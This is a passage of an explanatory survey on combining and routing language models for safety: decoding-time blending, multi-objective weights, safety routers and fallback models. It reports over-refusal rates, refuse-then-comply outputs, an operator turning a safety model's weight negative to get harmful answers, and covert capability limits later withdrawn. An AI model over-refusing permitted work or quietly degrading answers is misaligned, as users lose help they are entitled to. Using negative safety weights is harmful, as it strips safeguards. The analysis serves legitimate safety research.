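The main model also picks up the safety model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution.

The 40.0% refusal rate on XSTest probably overstates over-refusal, because the paper appears to count refusals across all 450 prompts, including unsafe ones that a model should refuse. In a separate experiment with the same main settings, the rate was 24.4%. But over-refusal doubled on OR-Bench-Hard, where the count does not include unsafe prompts.

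Lowering α reduces over-refusal only slightly, with a large loss of safety. Going from α = 0.5 to α = 0.1 cut refusals on AdvBench and HarmBench combined from 91.0% to 38.0%, but cut over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard only from 20.2% to 17.8%. The choice of safety model matters more. For Qwen2.5 7B Base, a 0.5-billion-parameter safety model led to refusals on 78.9% of XSTest, compared with 40.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller safety model was also less effective on HarmBench.

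By default, AlignBeam takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the main model alone, and it spends about 69% of that time finishing the three candidate replies. Its faster setting uses one candidate, no judge and three blended steps. This takes about twice as long as the main model alone and keeps roughly 80% of the safety improvement. SafeDecoding is much faster because it writes only one reply and blends only two tokens.

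### Testing the claims

If the opening of a reply matters most, a developer could write it themselves. Chawla and colleagues tried this by starting every reply with "I cannot comply with that request because" and letting the main model continue. The table compares this method with AlignBeam and with Llama Guard, a classifier that screens requests before the model answers. All refusal rates are for Llama 3.1 8B.

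| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JBB-Benign (harmless) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Fixed opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| Llama Guard | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 4.1 to 6.0 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 26.0% | 4.6 to 6.6 |

The fixed opening did slightly better than AlignBeam on harmful requests and took less time. Chawla and colleagues reply that AlignBeam over-refuses less, but its advantage is only 1.4 points on OR-Bench-Hard and 3 points on JBB-Benign, which has just 100 prompts.

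The comparison is also hard to interpret, because every reply begins with a refusal and so should count as one, including the replies to harmless requests. The scoring presumably left out the fixed sentence, but a user with a harmless question would still see it, so the fixed opening is not a practical alternative. Its score still suggests that much of AlignBeam's benefit on harmful requests comes from starting with a refusal, whichever model supplies it.

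Chawla and colleagues also tested how much the safety model's own training contributes by replacing that model with an untuned base model of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B still refused 69.4% of AdvBench prompts, down from 94.4%. They credit the remaining benefit to the search over several candidates, but this is doubtful because the same search with no further blending reached only 30.4%. A more likely explanation is that Qwen's base models already tend to refuse, since Qwen3 8B Base refused 91.9% of AdvBench prompts on its own.

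The judge mainly reduces over-refusal and contributes little to safety. Without it, refusals rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on AdvBench and from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest.

Like SafeDecoding, AlignBeam can produce a refusal followed by the harmful answer. This happened with the mathematics model when six tokens were blended, apparently because the model had never been trained on what should follow a refusal. Extending the blending to 20 tokens for this model greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

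AlignBeam's main results come from searching replies for 22 stock phrases such as "I cannot", so a reply that refuses and then complies counts as a refusal. Chawla and colleagues respond that separate judge models read each reply and catch these cases. For the mathematics model, the judges rated 91.3% of AdvBench replies harmless with AlignBeam and 46.9% without it. Replies that refuse and then comply therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

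The average improvement is smaller when measured by the judges, though. The share of harmless replies rose from 66.5% to 97.2% on AdvBench and from 54.2% to 89.2% on HarmBench, gains of about 31 and 35 points, compared with 53 and 51 points for refusals. Chawla and colleagues argue that the judges overstate the safety of the untreated models, which often produce harmless nonsense, and that the phrase count gives a lower bound on the true gain in safety. Their argument is reasonable if safety means deliberately declining, but the judges' smaller figures are the better measure if it means not producing harmful text.

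The phrase count may also miss polite refusals, which is how the researchers explain the finance model's lower score on WildJailbreak. They say the judge's rating rose in that case, but their full results show it falling slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

Chawla and colleagues report that AlignBeam lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on each of two tests. The mathematics model went from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K, which is good evidence that it lost little usefulness. The medical model went from 13.1% to 12.7% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The paper describes this as multiple-choice accuracy, but random guessing among four or five options would score at least 20%. With a starting score this low, the test could not have revealed much damage.

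The researchers also compared the medical model's written answers with reference answers, and the similarity scores changed by at most 1.5 points. This test is more informative, although similar wording does not guarantee correct medical advice. Both usefulness tests used a gentler mode, with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the safety model, so they don't establish how useful the model remains in the mode that produced the main safety results.

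AlignBeam compares better with other ways of combining models. For Qwen2.5 7B Base with a 7B safety model, judges rated 98.2% of HarmBench replies harmless with AlignBeam, 88.6% with proxy-tuning and 87.4% with SafeDecoding, and XSTest scores were similar for all three. On current evidence, AlignBeam is a good way to add refusals to a model that rarely refuses, as long as the requests are direct and the operator can accept slower replies and more over-refusal.

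### Weighing several preferences at once

Refusal is only one of the things a developer may want to control. A model can also be more or less brief, humorous or willing to give an opinion, and these preferences can conflict. Training a separate model for every possible balance would be impractical. In multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, the developer trains one model per objective and sets the balance when the system generates a reply:

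P(w) ∝ Π Pᵢ(w)^kᵢ,

where model i is tuned for objective i, and kᵢ is the weight of that objective. This is the weighted average of logits described earlier, so the weights add up to one.

By the reward formula behind proxy-tuning, a model tuned for reward rᵢ gives each reply a probability proportional to P_untuned × exp(rᵢ / β). Raising these probabilities to the powers kᵢ and multiplying them gives

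P_untuned × exp(Σ kᵢrᵢ / β),

which is what tuning a single model for the weighted sum of the rewards would produce. As with proxy-tuning, the result is exact for whole replies but only approximate when the system applies it token by token.

For example, suppose a model tuned for helpfulness begins its reply with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, while a model tuned for harmlessness begins with "Sure" 10% of the time and "Sorry" 90% of the time.

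| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | −1 | 99% |

The last row has a negative weight, which steers the system away from the harmlessness model's outputs. When Shi and colleagues lowered the weight on harmlessness from 0 to −4 in real models, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the system gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about setting fire to a house. An operator can therefore produce harmful text without a harmful model, by giving a safe one a negative weight.

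Shi and colleagues also combined three models that specialised in code, safety and general response quality. The table lists the models' weights in that order. Lower scores are better on ToxiGen, and higher scores are better on the other tests.

| Model or weights | Code | GSM8K | BBH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model (7B) | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model (13B) | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
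| General model (13B) | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

The combination beat all three models at code and kept toxicity close to zero when the code model had a weight of 0.75, but with equal weights it was worse at code than any of them. So equal weights do not guarantee an equal share of each model's strengths, and an operator has to test a weighting before relying on it.

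In a separate test with three objectives, MOD achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' weights. Retraining a model for each balance of objectives still worked better when the objectives were harmlessness and humour, though it took much more compute. MOD also needs every model in memory, and the models must share a vocabulary.

### Guiding each token with a reward

A system can also steer towards a preference for which no tuned model exists, as long as it has a reward model, which scores replies for the quality it wants. The difficulty is that reward models usually judge finished replies, while the system has to choose one token at a time. Reward-guided decoding therefore estimates a value Q(w), the reward the finished reply is likely to earn if the next token is w. It then adjusts the model's probabilities:

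P(w) ∝ P_model(w) × exp(Q(w) / α).

This amounts to adding Q(w) / α to each token's logit, so a smaller α makes the reward count for more.

Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, extend this to several models tuned for different purposes. At every step, each model proposes ten tokens. For a token w from model j, the system computes

Qⱼ(w) − α × KLⱼ,

where Qⱼ is the expected reward if model j finishes the reply, and KLⱼ measures how far model j's predictions are from those of a reference model. The token with the highest score wins, and all the models continue from it. Unlike Co-LLM, this needs no training to decide when to switch, but with two models the system has to estimate the outcome of 20 tokens at every step.

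In one example, two models answered that 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 equals −10, while Collab switched between them and got 0. Across seven test set-ups, GPT-4 rated Collab's replies as good as or better than each alternative's in 50% to 74% of cases. Because this includes ties, the lowest figures do not show a clear advantage. Collab also achieved up to 1.56 times the average reward of the alternatives, but this is less surprising because it chose its tokens to maximise that reward.

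Switching between two similar models worked poorly, and adding more varied models raised the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a limit on how far Collab can fall short of the ideal. This limit depends on how close the nearest model's original training goal is to the new one, so the guarantee is weak if none of the models was trained for anything like the target.

### Representing different communities

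All these methods assume that someone can express a preference as a reward or a tuned model. On many moral and political questions, people disagree about what a good answer is, and ordinary alignment tends to average their views. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) tries to keep the views separate by giving each community its own small model.

The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Mistral 7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news and social media. When a question arrives, these community models write comments, and a larger main model uses them in one of three ways:

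- **Overton mode** presents the range of reasonable views. The main model reads all six comments and summarises them in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable mode** answers from a viewpoint that the user names. The main model picks the comment that best reflects it and bases the reply on that comment.
- **Distributional mode** tries to match how a population would answer. The main model gives a probability for each answer after reading each comment separately, and the system averages the results with the formula d = Σ wᵢdᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of the population that community i represents.

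If three communities make up 30%, 30% and 40% of a population, and the main model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, 30% and 50% after reading their respective comments, the weighted average is 53%. None of the three modes requires access to the main model's weights, but distributional mode requires its answer probabilities.

In the original experiments, Overton mode covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average than the methods it was compared with. Steerable mode matched the most common survey answers of US demographic groups 50.8% of the time with Llama 2 13B and 56.4% with ChatGPT, compared with 45.6% and 53.1% for the best alternatives. Distributional mode brought answers closer to national surveys, by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. The researchers link this gap to the community models' mostly American training text. Adding a model trained on African culture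 reduced the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan survey answers by a further 6.7%, without harming results for unrelated countries.

An independent test was much less favourable. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, collected health questions on which people's values differ, such as whether to refuse a vaccination, and tested eight main models on them. The table averages the results for the aligned version of each model.

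| Method | Share of relevant values covered |
|---|---|
| Main model alone | 26.1% |
| Main model with a prompt asking for diverse views | 30.5% |
| Modular Pluralism, Overton mode | 20.1% |

The main model did better alone than with Modular Pluralism's six extra models, whether or not its prompt included a sentence of special instructions. Human raters and GPT-4 also preferred the replies produced with that sentence. Modular Pluralism was more competitive in distributional mode.

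Part of the gap comes from the measure, which checks a reply sentence by sentence and so favours longer replies. With ChatGPT, the prompted replies averaged 11.6 sentences and those from Modular Pluralism 5.2. But the summaries also seem to lose information. Shetty and colleagues found that the six community comments together covered 47.8% of the values, more than twice as much as the final replies. In the original paper, too, the main model's replies reflected only about half of the community models' comments.

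The models that write the comments may not need specialised training either. Ten copies of an ordinary Mistral 7B, each given a different role, covered 49.4% of the values. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) develops this approach in a system called EthosAgents.

### Who sets the weights

In multi-objective decoding, the weights are explicit, so an operator can set them or let each user choose. The balance between objectives is therefore easy to inspect and change, but whoever sets the weights can also lower the weight on safety or make it negative. In reward-guided decoding, the main decision is which reward model to use, and the values it encodes may be much harder to inspect than a list of weights.

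*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) sets the weights automatically, giving more weight in each block of text to whichever objectives the reply is serving worst. The method took less than 4.5% longer to run than similar methods, and it consistently protected the worst-served objective better than equal weights did. Both automatic and equal weighting did worse as the number of objectives grew to ten. The method still depends on a value judgement, since someone has to choose the objectives and decide that the worst-served one should take priority.

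Modular Pluralism takes its weights from population figures, such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. This makes sense for predicting a survey, but it gives small groups little influence, and an operator must still choose which population to use. Overton mode has no explicit weights, so the main model determines how much space each view receives. In steerable mode, the user names the viewpoint, but the main model selects the comment that represents it.

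Operators must first choose which communities to include, and a group without a model has a weight of zero. *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that a poorly chosen pool could reinforce stereotypes, and that hateful groups could seek representation by adding their own models. It says operators should check that no community model was built for malicious purposes, which leaves the operator to decide which views are acceptable.

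## Sending sensitive requests to a different model

An operator can also send sensitive messages to a different model instead of changing the first model's output. A safety router does this automatically. It works much like a cost-saving router, but chooses a model based on the risk in a message. Cost-saving routers ignore that risk and may route sensitive messages badly. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) found that RouteLLM, when set to send half of all requests to the stronger model, sent it harassment and self-harm requests 19 percentage points less often than comparable requests.

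### How a safety router works

A typical safety router follows four steps:

1. A classifier, usually a small model trained on examples of risky and harmless text, gives the conversation a risk score.
2. If the score passes the operator's threshold, the system stops the default model from answering.
3. A fallback model receives the same conversation and answers.
4. The default model takes over again, either at the next harmless message or when the user switches back.

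The classifier may check more than the user's messages. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks also cover files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

Some systems check for misuse in two stages. SC Media describes this design in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The first stage looks for signs of misuse in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything the first stage flags.

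The fallback model may be better or worse at the subject than the default. For a user in distress, the operator wants a model that responds more carefully. For a request about hacking, the operator may want a less capable model, so that even a full answer gives an attacker less help.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous messages are rare, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

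Suppose 500 out of a million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500. It flags 475 messages correctly and 9,995 wrongly, so only 4.5% of the 10,470 flagged messages contain such signs.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of messages that are risky, r is the share of risky messages that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless messages that it flags. The table keeps r at 95%.

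| Harmless messages flagged | Real alarms if 0.05% of messages are risky | Real alarms if 0.01% are risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 83% | 49% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but means missing more people at risk. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

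A second classifier can help by checking the requests that the first one flags. If it removes 95% of the false alarms in the example and keeps 95% of the sensitive requests, about 451 sensitive requests and 500 false alarms remain, so 47% of the flagged requests are now sensitive. This assumes that the second classifier can catch the first one's mistakes, which is less likely if both were trained on similar examples.

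### ChatGPT from September 2025

In 2025, news reports and lawsuits described people who had become delusional or suicidal during long conversations with chatbots. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that this router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models spend longer considering the context and, in its tests, followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

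Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models during conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had started testing a safety router that would send messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router chose a model for each message separately, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

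Many of the objections were about notice and choice. The Decoder reported that users were not notified of a switch and could confirm one only by asking. Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* describes the anger of GPT-4o users, many of whom preferred the older model's warmer manner. They had deliberately chosen GPT-4o, and the router overrode that choice in emotional conversations, where they were likely to care most about it.

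The router's scope was also in dispute. The September announcement had given acute distress as its example, but Turley's statement covered emotional topics in general. One user's technical review, which The Decoder cites, found that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model, along with questions about the model's own persona or awareness. The review is evidence that such switches happened, but not of how common they were across ChatGPT. Some critics found the system patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

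OpenAI kept the router and continued to name the active model only on request. On 3 October it made GPT-5 Instant, a faster chat model, the new fallback for messages from users in distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update had made GPT-5 Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking at handling distress. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether on 13 February 2026.

Users described the newer models as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by running GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and scoring 2,100 replies. It concluded that the models differed mainly in how they balanced caution against engagement, and not in empathy. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the models the router used, so the result applies only indirectly to the ChatGPT case.

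OpenAI has since described another way to handle personal risk. It trained a model to write short notes about earlier warning signs, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations that might otherwise look harmless. This addresses a weakness of judging each message separately and does not require a different model to answer.

### Did the router make ChatGPT safer?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported large safety improvements, but most of its figures do not measure the router. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, from 15 August and 3 October. The table gives the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules in deliberately difficult tests.

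| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Both columns show results for the default model answering by itself, so the gains come from retraining. OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in real use. Routing may account for some of that drop, because OpenAI attributes it to both the improved model and "additional safeguards".

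A comparison with GPT-4o is closer to what the router did. Clinicians judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. If the router detected 80% of such messages from GPT-4o users and sent them to this model, undesirable answers to all such messages would fall by about 42%. The 80% is an assumption, since neither the addendum nor the accompanying announcement gives a detection rate.

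Outside researchers struggle to fill this gap. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the ChatGPT website and half through the API, with another model playing a user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. On the website, GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as it did through the API, and its harmful behaviour was a little over half as intense.

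The router might explain part of this difference, since some of the website's replies under the GPT-4o label may have come from GPT-5. But the website can also add its own instructions and filters. With GPT-5, the website did slightly worse than the API. Kirgis and colleagues note that no one can test the router at scale through a program, because it operates only on the website. Comparing ChatGPT before and after the router's launch would not isolate the router's effect either, because GPT-5's behaviour also changed through the API, from mostly harmful in another benchmark's August results to mostly helpful in their own October results.

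*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) is a controlled test of safety routing, though with different models and requests. It uses recorded replies from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. The router used the text of each request to predict which model was least likely to give a harmful reply. The paper compares this router with sending every request to a single model, chosen using the same training data.

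When the test requests came from categories absent from the training data, the single model gave harmful replies to 23.0% of requests on average in pools of two models, and the router's rate was 0.7 points lower. This gain came almost entirely from choosing a better single model, since the router used both models in only 0.5% of the pools. When the test categories also appeared in training, the router did 2.4 points better than even the best single model chosen with hindsight.

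Safety routing therefore worked on familiar kinds of harmful request but barely helped on unfamiliar ones. Bhatti and Vaddina argue that the unfamiliar case matters more, because a safety router exists to handle requests unlike those it was tuned on. Sending every request to the safest model would also lead to more needless refusals, because the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

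### Fallback models for cyber and biology requests

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began rerouting requests to less capable fallback models when the requests could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

Anthropic's documents give the clearest evidence that routing itself has an effect. Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the same safeguards, far outscored the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. This fallback removed most of the extra capability on those tests. The result does not show how often the classifiers miss dangerous requests in real use.

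The safeguards also caught many harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied greatly between subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the evaluation company Vals AI on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures. So Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5's safeguards blocked them. On the company's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points.

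The same result illustrates why a fallback is mainly better than a refusal, since a user whose harmless question triggers the classifier usually still gets a good answer. Specialists who need the stronger model lose more when their questions are rerouted.

Anthropic has narrowed the biology classifier since then. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless content and retrained the classifier on new data produced from them. This reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so most of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic no longer considers risky enough to block. Work in areas such as virology and drug design still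 triggers the safeguards, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research.

The fallback model now depends on the subject. The table combines the current rules for the Fable models with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. "LLM development" covers a few tasks involved in building the most advanced language models.

| Model the user selected | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | LLM development |
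|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

OpenAI started with a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first the restriction applied to whole accounts, so a flagged user could also lose the stronger model for unrelated work.

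OpenAI's more recent safeguards rely less on switching models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI initially held a suspicious request while it ran a further check, and let Codex users retry with a faster, weaker model if they did not want to wait. Its later guidance, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, says only that the reply continues after the check or that the user may not receive it. For the API, *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and temporary loss of access. If a business does not give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, the whole organisation can lose access because of one user's activity.

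### Notice, error rates and appeals

Users of the Claude apps see a notice when the model switches and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays with the fallback model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves.

Anthropic was at first less open about its safeguards on requests related to LLM development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* contrasts these safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card (its technical safety report), with the visible cyber and biology filters. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it withdrew the policy of covert limits. These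 requests now lead to a visible fallback.

OpenAI also added notices after rerouting had begun. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained of false alarms and quoted the company's plan to add notifications to all its Codex products. OpenAI said that with the later retry option, Codex would not switch models silently.

The companies have published much less about accuracy. OpenAI expected its Codex rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", and Anthropic's 5% is the share of sessions with any alarm, true or false. Anthropic also says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. These figures don't show what share of alarms are false or how many dangerous requests get through, and an operator would need both to judge whether a threshold is set correctly.

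Both companies let users report mistakes, but the reports mainly help improve the classifiers. OpenAI warns that feedback on a reply does not immediately lift checks on an account. Users who are repeatedly blocked can contact support, and API customers can appeal before a seven-day restriction ends. Security professionals and biologists can apply to both companies for less restricted access, but usually have to verify their identity or organisation.

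A false alarm can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology classifier flags. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and says it charges only in the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates. If another model then answers, the user pays separately for that reply but gets a credit for the cost of having the new model reread the conversation.

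## When a group of models beats its best member

Running several models takes more computation than running one, so a collaboration normally has to beat its best single model to be worthwhile. In a stricter test, that model gets as many attempts, or as much computation, as the whole group. Groups pass the first test fairly often and the second much less often.

### The MoCo comparison

The broadest comparison is *MoCo*, in which Feng and colleagues tested two pools of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models in the specialised pool share an architecture but were trained on different instruction data. The general-purpose pool contains Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The 11 datasets cover question answering, mathematics, reasoning, safety, coding and instruction following. The main results cover 24 of the 26 methods in the MoCo library, and the table gives average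 scores for some of them.

| Method | Changes the members' weights | Specialised pool | General-purpose pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | No | 0.549 | 0.582 |
| Trained router | No | 0.552 | 0.539 |
| Router prompted with model descriptions | No | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Graph router | No | 0.565 | 0.644 |
| Cascade | No | 0.565 | 0.591 |
| LLM-Blender | No | 0.550 | 0.694 |
| Averaging next-token predictions | No | 0.450 | Not possible |
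| Logit contrast | No | 0.374 | Not possible |
| Greedy soup | Yes | 0.603 | Not possible |
| Sparta Alignment | Yes | 0.707 | 0.658 |
| Model Swarms | Yes | 0.729 | Not possible |

Logit contrast adds the predictions of the models that did best on practice questions and subtracts those of the models that did worst. Model Swarms searches for better weights by adjusting the weights of several models, guided by their scores on practice questions.

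In an area-by-area count of the published scores, collaboration beat the best single model in half the comparisons in the specialised pool and two-thirds of those in the general-purpose pool. The overall rate is about 56%, compared with the 61.0% that Feng and colleagues report.

In the specialised pool, the largest gains came from methods that change weights, so those gains are not evidence for collaboration at inference time. Among the methods that don't change the members' weights and cover all six areas, the best scored 0.565, only 1.6 points above the best single model. Inference-time methods did much better in the general-purpose pool, where merging was impossible. LLM-Blender gained 11.2 points, and a router that used only descriptions of the models gained 6.7.

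Instruction following accounts for a good part of the biggest gains. A reward model scored this area, and the researchers rescaled the scores before averaging them with those from the other areas. Without instruction following, Model Swarms' lead over the best single model falls from 18.0 points to 10.9, and LLM-Blender's falls from 11.2 to 8.4.

The comparison also favoured the groups. Many of the methods used practice questions, sometimes 1,000 or more per dataset, to train a component, rank the models or search for weights. Feng and colleagues did not fine-tune a single model on the same questions or give it as much compute as a group, for example by having it answer three times and taking a vote. The results therefore show that a group can beat one attempt by its best member, but not how much of the gain comes from having different models.

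### Safety results

The safety score combines TruthfulQA with CocoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply carry out.

| Method | Specialised pool | General-purpose pool |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| Model Swarms | 0.724 | Not possible |
| Greedy soup | 0.701 | Not possible |
| Graph router | 0.638 | 0.567 |
| Cascade | 0.631 | 0.457 |
| LLM-Blender | 0.558 | 0.478 |
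| Sparta Alignment | 0.551 | 0.556 |
| Multi-agent debate | 0.448 | 0.471 |

A method that raises the average score can still lower safety. LLM-Blender had the highest average in the general-purpose pool but was less safe than the best single model in both pools. In the specialised pool, debate improved mathematics scores but lowered safety by 13.8 points. Feng and colleagues found that revising answers works badly when the right response is a refusal. The graph router is the only inference-time method in this table that improved safety in both pools.

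The safety score combines truthfulness and refusals, so it does not show which of the two changed. Majority voting and two other methods score higher on safety than some of the methods above, but their scores cover only TruthfulQA because they cannot combine open-ended replies.

### Problems that no member solved

Feng and colleagues also looked at problems that none of the three specialised models solved alone. The collaborative systems solved 18.5% of these on average. The figure was 15.8% for general question answering, 14.1% for safety and 17.6% for coding. They call this collaborative emergence and conclude that new skills appear in the group.

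The conclusion does not follow, because the experiment had no repeated-sampling control. The models sampled their tokens at random, so a model could fail a problem once and solve it on the next attempt. Suppose each of three models solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. All three fail on the first attempt in 0.8³ = 51% of cases, and those problems then count as beyond them. Any one of the models would still have a 20% chance of solving such a problem on a second attempt, without collaboration.

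Guessing can also solve multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. With four options, random answers would solve 25% of them on average, more than the 15.8% that the systems achieved on general question answering. The highest rate in safety was 27.0%, for logit contrast, which had the second-lowest average score of any method in that pool. A method that changes many answers will correct some wrong ones, even if it makes a larger number of right answers wrong.

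Some of the systems had also received extra training. Sparta Alignment solved 38.1% of the coding problems that the original models had failed to solve, but it had fine-tuned those models first. Some real emergence is possible, since a model that reads three partly correct solutions may be able to combine them into a correct one. To measure it, researchers would need to give the best single model as many attempts as the group had and subtract the problems it then solved.

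### Why merging won in one study and lost in another

In *MoCo*, the greedy soup, a merging method, beat the best single model in all six areas, while averaging the models' predictions did so in none. By contrast, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, found that merging did worse than averaging predictions and that routing did best.

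The models were LoRA adapters for the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2. The main tests combined ten adapters, each trained on a cluster of similar tasks, and measured performance on 256 tasks without giving the system a label for the task. The two studies differ in several ways that affect the result.

| | *MoCo* | Adapter study |
|---|---|---|
| What the models learned | Different sets of general instructions | Different clusters of tasks |
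| Tuning of the combination | Separately for each dataset | Once for all 256 tasks |
| What a router does | Picks one model to write the reply | Mixes the adapters' weights afresh for each token |
| Measure | Quality of complete replies | Probability given to the correct text |

Adapters trained on different tasks are harder to average. When Lotfi and colleagues blended pairs of them, the blend worked reasonably well across both tasks, but using the right adapter for each input worked better. *MoCo*'s specialised models probably had more in common, and methods such as Model Swarms could search for the best weights for each dataset.

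Lotfi and colleagues measured loss, which favours averaging predictions. The loss is −ln(p) when a model gives the correct token a probability of p. If two adapters give it 90% and 10%, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. Averaging the two predictions gives 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The loss of averaged predictions is never higher than the members' average loss, but merging weights has no such guarantee. The loss is also calculated as if all the earlier text were correct. In *MoCo*, the system had to continue from its own tokens, so a bad choice could spoil the rest of the reply.

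Routing in the adapter study is a form of merging in which the mixture depends on the input and is learned through further training. Its success fits *MoCo*'s finding that weight-level methods work well when the developer can tune them to the task. Even a plain average of the ten adapters' weights beat the study's single-model baseline, one adapter trained on all 256 tasks.

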